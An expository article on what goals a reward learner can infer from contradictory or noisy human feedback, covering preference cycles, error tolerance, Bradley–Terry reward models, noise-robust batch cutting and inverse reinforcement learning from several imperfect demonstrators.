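# What Goals Can Be Inferred from Inconsistent Human Feedback

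## How feedback narrows down a goal, and what a contradiction does to it

Reward learning is a type of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from what people do instead of being given the goal as a formula. Engineers use it because most everyday aims are hard to write as formulas. Nobody has an equation for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers, so AI companies train chatbots on large numbers of these judgments. Roboticists collect demonstrations for the same reason. The approach assumes that people have a goal and that their feedback mostly agrees with it, but people contradict themselves and each other. There may then be no goal that fits all the feedback exactly, and if the system is allowed to tolerate mismatches, nearly every goal may fit.

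A *goal*, or reward function, is a rule that scores outcomes or answers, where a higher score is better. The *intended goal* is the one that the people giving feedback, or the designers, want the system to have. The learner cannot observe it directly and has to infer it from evidence.

### Feedback as a set of constraints

Most of that evidence comes in three forms. In a comparison, a person looks at two answers and picks the better one. In a rating, the person judges a single answer, with a thumbs-up or a number. In a demonstration, the person does the task while the learner watches. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treated all of these as choices from a set of options, each informative because the person could have chosen something else. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration has as many as there are ways to do the task. Praising a robot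 amounts to choosing what it did over what the person had expected it to do, and even switching it off in a panic is a choice of stopping over carrying on. If the person chooses perfectly, every choice gives the learner the same kind of constraint: the chosen option must score at least as high as every alternative.

A single demonstration therefore places many constraints on the goal, while a single comparison places only one. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) mapped which goals remained possible after five pieces of feedback of a single kind. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible goals. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, because they can rank any two courses of action, including poor ones that a competent demonstrator would never show.

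In the late 1970s, before reward learning existed, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described this kind of elimination for learning concepts, and the same procedure works for goals. The learner begins with a *hypothesis class*, which is all the goals it can consider, and deletes every goal that the feedback contradicts. The goals that agree with all the feedback so far form the *version space*. The order of the feedback doesn't affect which goals remain, and the learner never restores a deleted goal.

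Permanently ruling out goals is safe only if the feedback is correct. One mistake by the person rules out the intended goal, and a few can rule out every goal. According to the online textbook ArtInt, a version space easily collapses to the empty set. In its example, a learner tries to work out which articles a user reads, and a single unexpected article is enough to leave it with no rule.

### Three answers in a circle

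Suppose a chatbot has written three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. The hypothesis class consists of the six possible strict rankings of these answers. A rater compares the answers two at a time and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Even a careful rater can produce a cycle of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons. For example, A might beat B on accuracy, B might beat C on clarity, and C might beat A on brevity. A majority vote can also produce a cycle, even if each rater is consistent. Whatever the cause, every ranking of A, B and C conflicts with at least one label.

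| Ranking, best first | Labels it contradicts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 2 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 |

The number of rankings that remain depends on the *error tolerance*, which is how much a goal may disagree with the feedback and still stay in the version space. At a tolerance of zero, no ranking remains. At one, three remain, each with a different answer on top. At two, all six remain, so the feedback has ruled nothing out. Only the learner's tolerance changes between these cases, while the labels stay the same, and no tolerance leaves exactly one ranking.

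Tolerance can also limit how far off each example is, rather than how many labels are wrong. In *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency*, Hirsh extended Mitchell's method to keep hypotheses that miss some of the data by a small amount, assuming that a slight change to the description of each bad example would make it a good one. This suits small measurement errors, such as a thermometer that reads half a degree high. It helps much less with the circle, because no label there is a near miss and nothing identifies which of the three is the mistake.

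So far the class has contained only strict rankings. If it also contains goals that give equal scores, and a tie counts as agreement, then one goal passes even at zero tolerance. The labels require A to score at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C at least as high as A, which is possible only if all three score equally. A goal that scores everything equally satisfies any list of "at least as high" constraints, even a contradictory one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* makes the same point about demonstrations. All behaviour is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so that reward is always a possible solution.

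The indifferent goal is useless for choosing an answer, and it can also make a measure of progress misleading. Larian and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the region of reward weights that meets every constraint, with a smaller volume meaning a better-identified goal. The circle shrinks that volume to zero, the best possible value, because the only weights left score A, B and C equally. This case does not arise for Larian and colleagues because they study a teacher who picks feedback to convey one fixed reward. It would arise with real raters, and a learner that tracked only the volume would treat the goal as fully identified.

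In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed the problem that the indifferent goal and many others fit an expert's behaviour equally well. They added a rule for choosing among the rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal, which was to pick one that separates that behaviour as far as possible from the alternatives. They reasonably called this rule a heuristic, since nothing in the expert's behaviour supports it.

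### Why a learner cannot do without a bias

Such a rule is called an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner choose one goal over another that fits the data equally well. At a tolerance of one, three rankings fit the circle, each with a single error, and only the inductive bias determines which answer the chatbot gives the user. A learner that gives the least weight to the oldest label will discard "A over B" and put B on top, while one that gives the least weight to the newest will discard "C over A" and put A on top. One that favors short answers will choose whichever is shortest. Two engineers could therefore train on this rater's labels and ship systems that give different answers, and no label would show which of them was right.

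Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias cannot generalise. For ten pairs of answers, such a learner's hypothesis class contains every possible way of picking a winner in each pair, with no requirement that the picks fit together. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, hypotheses. Labelling seven of the pairs leaves eight. For each of the three unlabelled pairs, four of these hypotheses favour one answer and four favour the other. Every unlabelled pair is split evenly like this, however many other pairs have been labelled, so the learner can only repeat what the rater told it. To predict anything new, it has to exclude some hypotheses in advance or favour some over others.

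ArtInt separates these two remedies. A language bias restricts which hypotheses the learner can express, and a preference bias ranks those it can express. Mitchell's elimination procedure has only a language bias, so people sometimes wrongly describe it as unbiased.

The six rankings in the example are a language bias too. Three pairs allow eight combinations of winners, of which six are rankings and two are circles. Excluding the circles lets a learner conclude from A over B and B over C that A beats C, without asking anyone. It also makes the rater's three labels contradictory. If the class includes the circles, the contradiction disappears, because one hypothesis matches all three labels at zero tolerance. That hypothesis has no best answer, though, so no scoring rule can express it and a system cannot pursue it as a goal. Feedback is inconsistent only relative to some hypothesis class,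 and here the conflict comes from the assumption that the rater has a goal at all.

### The ambiguity that consistent feedback leaves

Even unlimited feedback from a flawless rater does not narrow a goal down to a single reward function. This is a different problem, and usually a milder one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity remains for the common kinds of feedback. It treats a source of feedback as a function *f* from reward functions to data. If *f*(R) = *f*(R′), then R and R′ produce exactly the same data, and no amount of it can tell them apart. It treats the use of the learned reward, such as computing the best behaviour, as a second function *g*. The ambiguity is harmless when any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result in use,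 that is, when *f*(R) = *f*(R′) guarantees *g*(R) = *g*(R′).

A standard case is potential shaping. If a reward function is changed so that a robot gains ten points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses ten whenever it leaves, the changes cancel on every round trip (ignoring the discount on later rewards) and the best plan stays the same. In general, the new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the old one plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount. Expert demonstrations cannot reveal which of the two rewards is correct, but the difference doesn't matter for a robot that only needs to act well in the same house. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback identify the reward well enough to compute optimal behaviour in the environment where people gave the feedback.

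Comparisons without errors show which outcomes are better, but not by how much. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 10 for three outcomes give the same order as rewards of 0, 9 and 10. Suppose an agent can choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin flip between the best and the worst. The coin flip is worth 5 on average under both sets of rewards, so the agent should take it if the middle outcome is worth 1 and refuse it if the middle outcome is worth 9.

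The problem is worse when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to rain or sunshine with equal chances. A reward of 10 for rain and 0 for sunshine has the same average as the reverse, so we cannot tell the two rewards apart from behaviour in that environment. In a new environment where the action always leads to rain, it is worth 10 under one reward and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on where an action leads, a reward that fits the old data can take any value in the new environment wherever the dynamics have changed. They conclude that if the two environments barely overlap, the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

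The circle poses a different problem. Skalse and colleagues assume that people generate the data in the way the learner supposes, so the intended goal is always among the candidates, though they note that human demonstrations rarely fit this assumption. The candidates in their setting usually lead to the same action, whereas the three rankings that remain at a tolerance of one lead to three different actions. Asking the same rater again may only produce the same circle.

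### From comparisons to a trained system

Engineers who train language models seldom delete goals outright. They let every goal stay possible and ask how probable it makes the labels. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

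Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of nine raises it to 99.99%. The scores have no fixed zero, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. In the usual pipeline, people first compare pairs of answers. Engineers then train a *reward model*, which scores answers, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this step as logistic regression on reward differences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

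Under the formula, some disagreement is informative, because how often raters pick the worse answer shows how close the two scores are. Error-free comparisons could not distinguish rewards of 0, 1 and 10 from rewards of 0, 9 and 10, but the formula predicts different error rates for them. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can, oddly, reveal more than perfect ones, though this relies on unlimited data and on errors that follow the formula exactly.

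Scores cannot reproduce preferences that form a circle. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly when each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. Multiplying these odds around a circle always gives 1, because the numbers cancel. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one each time, the product is 8, so no scores fit.

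Training still runs when no set of scores can match the feedback. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it settles on a compromise, the closest preferences that scores can express, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. In their test on simulated data of this kind, the learned scores were still getting closer to that compromise after 131,072 comparisons, but the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for data that scores could match. A low error on the scores would not have revealed the error in the probabilities.

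For the single circle, with one label per pair, the compromise is indifference, with all three scores equal. Consistent labels do not always give such a definite result. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* recounts Ford's 1957 result that best-fitting scores exist only if the items cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison against the other. The circle meets this condition, but the labels of a rater who picks A over B, B over C and A over C do not, because A has never lost and every increase in its score improves the fit. Training would raise A's score forever without a penalty on large scores or an engineer to end the run, both of which are again forms of inductive bias.

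If the rater of the circle compares the first pair a second time and still prefers A to B, the best fit no longer scores the three answers equally, even though the rater's opinions haven't changed. It gives A about a 70% chance against B and a 60% chance against C, and gives C a 60% chance against B, so the ranking is A, C, B. That ranking contradicts two of the four labels. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B each contradict only one, so a learner that minimized the number of contradicted labels would have kept those two and rejected A, C, B. With this rater, the choice of which pair to repeat determines which answer ranks first, since repeating B against C puts B first and repeating C against A puts C first.

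## Preference labels of which a known share are wrong

The rater who produced the circle may have had no goal for a learner to find. A more hopeful case is a *noisy teacher*, a rater who has a goal but sometimes gives the wrong label by mistake. If we know roughly what share of the labels are wrong, we can set the learner's error tolerance to match. How well this works depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

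### Cutting the space of rewards in batches

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to simulated robots. Its hypothesis class contains every reward function that a small neural network can express. A rater watches two short clips of a robot moving and picks the better one. Every candidate reward gives each clip a total score, so each label cuts the space into candidates that score the chosen clip higher and candidates that don't.

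In each round, the learner draws 16 candidates from the remaining space, uses them to plan new motions, and looks for pairs of clips that divide them. It shows a pair to the rater only if at least five of the 16 disagree with the rest, so either answer is evidence against some of them. After ten labels, it cuts the space and starts the next round. Xie and colleagues prove that if every label is correct, the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. Reducing the learned reward's mistakes to a tenth then takes a roughly fixed number of extra comparisons, whereas a learner that asked about random pairs would need about ten times its previous total.

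The strict form of the method keeps a candidate reward only if it agrees with all ten labels. As in Mitchell's elimination procedure, the first false label permanently eliminates the intended reward, and later correct labels only narrow down the remaining wrong candidates.

To handle false labels, the learner gives each candidate reward one vote for every label in the batch that it agrees with, and keeps every candidate with at least ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋ votes. Here N is the number of labels in the batch, γ is the largest share of false labels the engineer expects, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the share of false labels is at most γ, the intended reward agrees with all the correct labels and so has enough votes to be kept, without the learner having to identify the false ones.

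With a batch of ten labels and an allowance of 20%, a candidate reward must match at least eight labels. The learner therefore keeps the intended reward if two labels in the batch are false, but permanently discards it if three are, even if every label in every other batch is correct.

The limit applies to each batch separately, which makes it stricter than it looks. Suppose a rater has a 20% chance of getting each label wrong, independently of the others. A batch of ten then contains two false labels on average, but about 32% of batches contain three or more. Xie and colleagues ran 80 batches on one of their tasks with false labels, and this rater would have far less than a one-in-a-billion chance of staying within the allowance in all 80. For a 99% chance, the engineer would have to allow seven false labels in ten, a test so weak that a reward and its exact opposite could both pass. If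 the same 800 labels were split into eight batches of 100, an allowance of about a third would be enough, because the share of mistakes varies less in a large batch. The problem doesn't arise in the experiments if, as the description suggests, Xie and colleagues flipped exactly the stated share of every batch, but real raters would not spread their mistakes so evenly.

The guarantee also covers only the intended reward. An allowance of 100% would meet it, because the learner would discard nothing. The learner also never discards the indifferent goal. In practice the search for candidates tends to avoid that goal, because it replaces the yes-or-no vote with a smooth curve on which a tie counts as only half a vote, which favours rewards that score the chosen clips clearly higher. The robot then acts on the average of the candidates found. The smooth curve and the averaging are both inductive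 biases.

### What the simulations found

To test the method, Xie and colleagues replaced the rater with a program that ranked clips by the true reward, then flipped a random selection of the labels in each batch. The baseline used the standard Bradley–Terry model to train reward models on comparisons. The table gives average scores over five runs on three standard control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged figure walk, and making a humanoid stand up. The second column gives the score of a planner that used the true reward.

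| Task | True reward | Method | 0% false | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 148.6 | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| | | Baseline | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| Walker | 472.9 | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| | | Baseline | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| Humanoid | 210.1 | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |
| | | Baseline | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |

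With correct labels, batch cutting and the baseline score similarly on Cartpole and Walker. With 30% false labels on Cartpole, batch cutting still reaches about 75% of the score that the true reward gives, while the baseline reaches 29%. The humanoid results are less clear, because neither method comes near the true reward's score even with perfect labels, and the runs vary a lot. False labels also lower batch cutting's scores. On a task where a four-legged robot had to stand on its back feet, and where scores closer to zero are better, 20% false labels lowered batch cutting's score from −44 to −76 and the baseline's from −62 to −101.

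One likely reason for the baseline's losses is how it treats a false label on an easy pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater has only about a one-in-8,000 chance of preferring the worse of two clips whose scores are nine points apart. A single such label therefore counts heavily against the true scores, and training moves the two clips' scores closer together to fit it. In batch cutting, the intended reward loses one vote to such a label, however far apart the clips are.

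The comparison favours batch cutting in one respect, because in the main tests Xie and colleagues set its allowance to the true share of false labels but gave the baseline no such number, although engineers can also build a fixed error rate into a Bradley–Terry model. They also tested wrong allowances on the Walker task with 20% of labels false. Performance dropped sharply with no allowance but hardly changed with an allowance of 30%. They expect a higher allowance to require more comparisons in general, since each batch then removes less. Guessing too high therefore seems safer than guessing too low, at least on this task and for an overestimate of ten percentage points.

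### Why random errors are easier to survive

The theory of learning from false labels dates from the 1980s. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied a learner that learns to sort items into two classes from labels that are each wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past searches, some of which missed the contraband. Preference comparisons fit this setup because a goal divides pairs of answers into two classes, those where the first answer is better and those where the second is.

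Since no rule may fit all the labels, Angluin and Laird had the learner pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest. The correct rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, which happens at rate η. Now take a rule that misjudges a share d of the items. It disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, which happens at rate d(1 − η), and when it is right and the label is wrong, which happens at rate (1 − d)η. Together these give

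η + d(1 − 2η)

When a share η of labels is wrong at random and η is below one half, an incorrect rule disagrees with more of the labels, on average, than the correct rule does. For example, if 20% of labels are wrong, a rule that misjudges a tenth of the items disagrees with 26% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 20%. Random errors narrow this gap but never reverse it, so we can identify the correct rule with enough labels.

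The lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, and the number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference. Random errors therefore multiply the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)². This multiplier is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. At 50% the labels carry no information. The bound that Angluin and Laird prove is looser, because the number of labels it requires also rises with the square of the accuracy wanted, but they cite a tighter calculation by Laird that removes this extra requirement. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, proved that no method can avoid the factor when errors are common, because the information in each label shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2η)².

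Even when a learner has enough labels, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them can be computationally intractable. Angluin and Laird also prove that this can happen with very simple kinds of rule.

If each answer is wrong independently, the learner can also ask each question several times and take the majority answer. At an error rate of 20%, the majority of five answers is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 15 about 0.4%. Angluin and Slonim point out in *Randomly Fallible Teachers* that repetition fails when the teacher doesn't know the answer, because the teacher still won't know it when asked again.

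Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the worst case. Each example has a chance η of being controlled by an adversary who knows the intended rule and everything about the learner's current state. The adversary can replace both the item and its label. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless η is less than ε/(1 + ε). More examples or computing power don't remove this limit. A learner can guarantee 90% accuracy only if the adversary controls less than about 9% of the examples.

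In the proof, an adversary makes two goals indistinguishable to the learner. Suppose the goals differ only on one pair of answers, which makes up a tenth of all comparisons, and the adversary controls 100 of 1,100 comparisons. The 1,000 honest comparisons include about 100 on the disputed pair, all labeled correctly. The adversary uses all 100 of its comparisons to give that pair the opposite label. The learner then sees about 100 labels each way, and would see the same if the other goal were the intended one. If the 100 errors had instead fallen at random across all 1,100 comparisons, only about ten would have hit the disputed pair, and correct labels would have outnumbered wrong ones there by about 100 to 10.

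Learning is still possible when the noise rate is just below the limit of ε/(1 + ε), but it takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap between the noise rate and the limit.

A learner can halve the adversary's damage by flipping a coin on the disputed pair. It is then wrong half the time whichever goal is intended, instead of always wrong under one of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that learners can halve the damage in general with a reasonable number of examples, which settled a question from 1999. The paper also considers an adversary who can only flip labels, but chooses which ones after seeing the whole dataset. If this adversary flips a share η of the labels, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is 2η with fixed answers and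 η with random ones.

An adversary who flips 20% of the labels can therefore cause errors on 40% of the pairs. Suppose a rival goal disagrees with the intended one on four pairs in a batch of ten, and the adversary flips the labels on two of those four. The intended goal then matches eight labels. The rival also matches eight, because it agrees with the six undisputed labels and the two flipped ones. A learner that allows for 20% wrong labels keeps both goals, and the adversary can do the same in every batch. If the two flips are random instead, both land on disputed pairs only about 13% of the time. Otherwise the rival matches six labels or fewer and the learner discards it. The rival's chance of lasting three batches is about 0.2%.

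The intended goal is easier to identify when label errors are random than when an adversary chooses them. An adversary puts every error on pairs where the intended goal and its rival differ, while random errors also fall on pairs where the two goals agree, and there they count equally against both.

Errors can also concentrate on particular items without any adversary. Nobody can predict a *random error* from the item the rater is judging, but a *systematic error* follows a pattern in the items, so a learner can learn it. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, *a* and *b*, which make up 10% and 90% of the data. The correct label for both is "positive", but the teacher mislabels *a* 60% of the time and *b* 48% of the time. The correct rule then disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that labels only *a* negative disagrees with 47.2%. Although fewer than half of all the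 labels are wrong, the wrong rule fits them better, and more data strengthens the evidence for it. Experiments on people are needed to determine whether their mistakes are random in this sense.

### When mistakes measure the strength of a preference

Up to this point, false labels have only made learning harder. Under the Bradley–Terry model they also carry information, and turning the formula around gives the size of the gap between two scores. If the rater prefers A to B in a share p of repeated comparisons, the gap is

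r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a rater picks A 88% of the time, the estimated gap is about 2, and at 99% it is about 4.6. If the rater always picks A, there is no finite best estimate.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show why this matters with a gamble much like the earlier coin flip. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some other amount. It should gamble if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9, yet a rater who compares outcomes without mistakes gives the same labels in both cases. If the rater's mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, we could tell the cases apart, because the frequency of mistakes would show how the gap between the win and the safe option compares with the gap between the safe option and the loss.

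In practice, those mistakes can be too rare to be useful. With a win worth 11, the rater would pick the safe option over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons, and with a win worth 9, about once in 8,100. Telling the two cases apart with 95% reliability would take roughly 50,000 comparisons of that pair. Inconsistency is most informative when the options are close. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the rater would make this mistake 25% of the time in the first case and 29% in the second, and about 1,400 comparisons would be enough.

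The labels don't determine the absolute size of the reward gaps. Knox and colleagues note that scaling up all the rewards has the same effect on the labels as making the rater less noisy, so a careless rater with strong preferences can be indistinguishable from a careful one with weak preferences. This doesn't matter for the gamble, because whether to take it depends only on the ratio of the two gaps.

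The measurement fails if how often the rater makes mistakes doesn't depend on the gap. Suppose a random 10% of labels are wrong, as in Angluin and Laird's model. The rater then picks the safe option over the win about 10% of the time, whether the win is worth 11 or 9, and picks the loss over the safe option equally often. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model estimates both gaps as 2.2. It therefore treats the win as exactly as good as the loss is bad, so it is indifferent to the gamble in both cases.

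Knox and colleagues also question whether people compare outcomes. They propose that people judge *regret*, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available decisions. A rater who judges regret and thinks the gamble is worth taking prefers it to the safe option even after seeing it lose, while one who thinks it is not worth taking prefers the safe option even to a win. These labels show which option the rater thinks is better even if the rater makes no mistakes. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret always identify the best behaviour, with or without errors. When they asked people to choose between routes in a simple delivery game, regret predicted the choices better than the total reward within each clip did. Whether a learner needs a rater's mistakes therefore depends on what the rater is judging.

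If raters do compare total reward over clips of equal length, their labels cannot determine the zero point of the rewards, even when their mistakes are well-behaved. This matters because adding the same amount to the reward for every step can reverse the task. An agent that loses a point per step will hurry to a goal that ends the episode, but if the shift makes it gain a point per step, it will avoid the goal to keep collecting points.

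### Where the error share comes from

Suppose a rater prefers clip A to clip B in 80% of repeated comparisons. An engineer who uses batch cutting with a 20% allowance treats the other 20% as false labels, while one who fits the Bradley–Terry model treats them as evidence that A leads B by only 1.4 points. More labels can sometimes distinguish these interpretations. If the rater also prefers B to C 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 94% of the time, while a constant error rate predicts 80%. But this tests only the two assumptions the engineer thought of, and a result of 87% would fit neither.

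Angluin and Laird found a way to estimate the error rate from the labels themselves. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the error rate, and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate in the hypothesis class estimates the error rate. The learner starts by guessing that the rate is below 1/4, then tries 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing more labels each time, and stops when the best rule's disagreement rate falls clearly below the guess. The number of labels needed is modest and again grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)².

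The method works only if the correct rule is in the hypothesis class and the errors are independent, with a single rate below one half. In the example with items a and b, the wrong rule fits best, so the lowest disagreement rate is 47.2% even though 49.2% of the labels are false. If the rater whose preferences form a circle gives the same three answers a thousand times, the best ranking contradicts a third of the labels, so the estimated error rate is a third. Yet the rater has never changed an answer, and nothing in the labels shows that any was a mistake.

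Xie and colleagues could set the allowance correctly because their own program flipped the labels. With human raters, an engineer has to estimate the share of wrong labels, for example by mixing in comparisons whose correct answers are known and assuming that the raters make mistakes at the same rate on the rest.

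## Several imperfect demonstrators of one task

With demonstrations, we can assume a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible, whereas an allowance for false labels counts mistakes regardless of how much each one matters. For example, a trainee driver who takes a slightly slow route every day never drives optimally, but no trip takes more than a few minutes longer than necessary. An engineer who knows this can still learn a lot from the trainee about what makes a trip good.

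*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward. Many rewards usually fit the demonstrations, and together they form the *feasible reward set*, which is the version space for demonstrations. In its strict form, the set contains every reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Two demonstrators who act differently then fit the same reward only if both behaviours are optimal under it, which is rarely the case when the demonstrators differ in skill.

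### A separate tolerance for each demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study data from several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each demonstrator comes with a declared bound ε, which is the furthest their behaviour can fall short of the best possible under the true reward. The learner keeps a reward r only if every demonstrator satisfies

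(best achievable return under r) − (demonstrator's return under r) ≤ ε

A demonstrator's return is a weighted average of the rewards for each action in each situation. Each weight is how often the demonstrator takes that action in that situation, with later steps counting for less. Because this average is linear in the rewards, each bound is a set of linear constraints on them, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraints. Kim and colleagues also fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. Otherwise, dividing every reward by 1,000 would bring any demonstrator within almost any bound.

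Suppose the task has a single step with three possible actions, a, b and c. One demonstrator always picks a and another always picks b. A reward is three numbers that sum to 1, one for each action, and a demonstrator falls short by the difference between the highest number and the number for their own action. If the bound on this shortfall is 0 for both demonstrators, the only rewards that fit are those that tie a and b at the top, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If a third demonstrator always picks c, also with a bound of 0, the only reward that fits is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which favors no action over another.

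With only the first two demonstrators and bounds of 0.2, the learner keeps (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because b falls short by exactly 0.2. It drops (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), because b falls short by 0.3. With bounds of 1, it keeps every reward, since no action can fall short by more than 1. The table shows the share of all possible rewards that the learner keeps.

| Actions demonstrated | All bounds 0 | All bounds 0.2 | All bounds 1 |
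|---|---|---|---|
| a | 33% | 48% | 100% |
| a and b | A line, with no area | 17% | 100% |
| a, b and c | A single point | 8% | 100% |

This hypothesis class includes the indifferent goal, unlike the six strict rankings in the earlier circle, so the contradiction leaves the learner with indifference instead of an empty set. If the intended reward is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an engineer wrongly declares all three demonstrators optimal, the learner discards the intended reward. Checking for an empty set would not catch the error, because the indifferent goal still satisfies the learner's constraints.

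Kim and colleagues rule this situation out by assuming that the declared bounds never exclude the true reward. The equivalent in batch cutting is to set the allowance at least as high as the real share of false labels. When the bounds are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching how well the learned reward performs on held-out data. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb and that a more principled method is still needed. Someone also has to judge that performance by a standard other than the learned reward, because an indifferent reward would pass if judged by itself.

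Extra information can make the contradiction detectable again. If an engineer knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by some minimum margin, Kim and colleagues add this as another linear constraint, which rules out any reward that is indifferent between the two. In the example with three bounds of 0, if the engineer adds that the first demonstrator beats the third by at least 0.1, no reward satisfies all the constraints. The engineer then knows that at least one of the declarations is wrong, but not which one.

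### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the feasible set, since it only adds constraints. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than their largest shortfall under any reward in the current set. In the example, once the demonstrators who pick a and b have bounds of 0, c falls furthest short under the reward (0.5, 0.5, 0), where its shortfall is 0.5. A third demonstrator who picks c therefore narrows the set only if their bound is below 0.5.

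They also give a simpler test based on coverage. It uses a reward that scores everything already demonstrated equally and everything else at zero. This reward always satisfies the earlier constraints, but a newcomer who spends time on new actions does worse under it, so a small enough bound rules the reward out. The bound must be below the share of time spent on new actions divided by the number of situation–action pairs already seen. That threshold becomes very small in a large environment, but the test is only a sufficient condition, so a newcomer who fails it may still narrow the set of rewards.

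*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where one demonstrator is known to be optimal and the others have known limits on how far they fall short of optimal. Its example is a racing team that wants to learn the goals of professional drivers but also has recordings of test drivers and trainees. If the optimal expert picks action 1, then action 1 is at least as good as action 2. If a second expert with a limit of ξ picks action 2, then action 1 is better by no more than ξ.

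The second expert adds no information if it acts exactly like the first, or if its bound ξ is so loose that any reward would meet it. An extra expert is most useful when it acts differently from the first but performs nearly as well. The bound is also weaker for actions the expert rarely takes. If the expert takes an action only a tenth of the time in some situation, that action could be up to ten times ξ worse than the best one. Poiani and colleagues prove that learning this smaller set of rewards accurately takes at least as much data as learning from the optimal expert alone, and can take much more when the weaker experts act unpredictably.

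Without an optimal expert, the example doesn't determine whether a or b is better. With bounds of 0.2, the set also contains rewards such as (0.27, 0.27, 0.46), under which nobody took the best action.

### Recovering the optimum without seeing it

Kim and colleagues nevertheless prove two results about recovering the rewards that fit an unseen optimal demonstrator. Both limit how far the truly optimal behaviour can fall short of the best possible behaviour under any recovered reward. If the shortfall is zero, the truly optimal behaviour is optimal under every recovered reward, although other behaviour may be equally good under some of them.

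The first result applies when some mixture of the demonstrators acts almost optimally. The distance is then at most the mixture's average bound plus the difference between how the mixture and the optimal demonstrator spend their time. For example, suppose a demonstrator with a bound of 0.1 takes the right action 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Each frequency differs from the optimum by 0.1, so the truly optimal action can fall short by at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.

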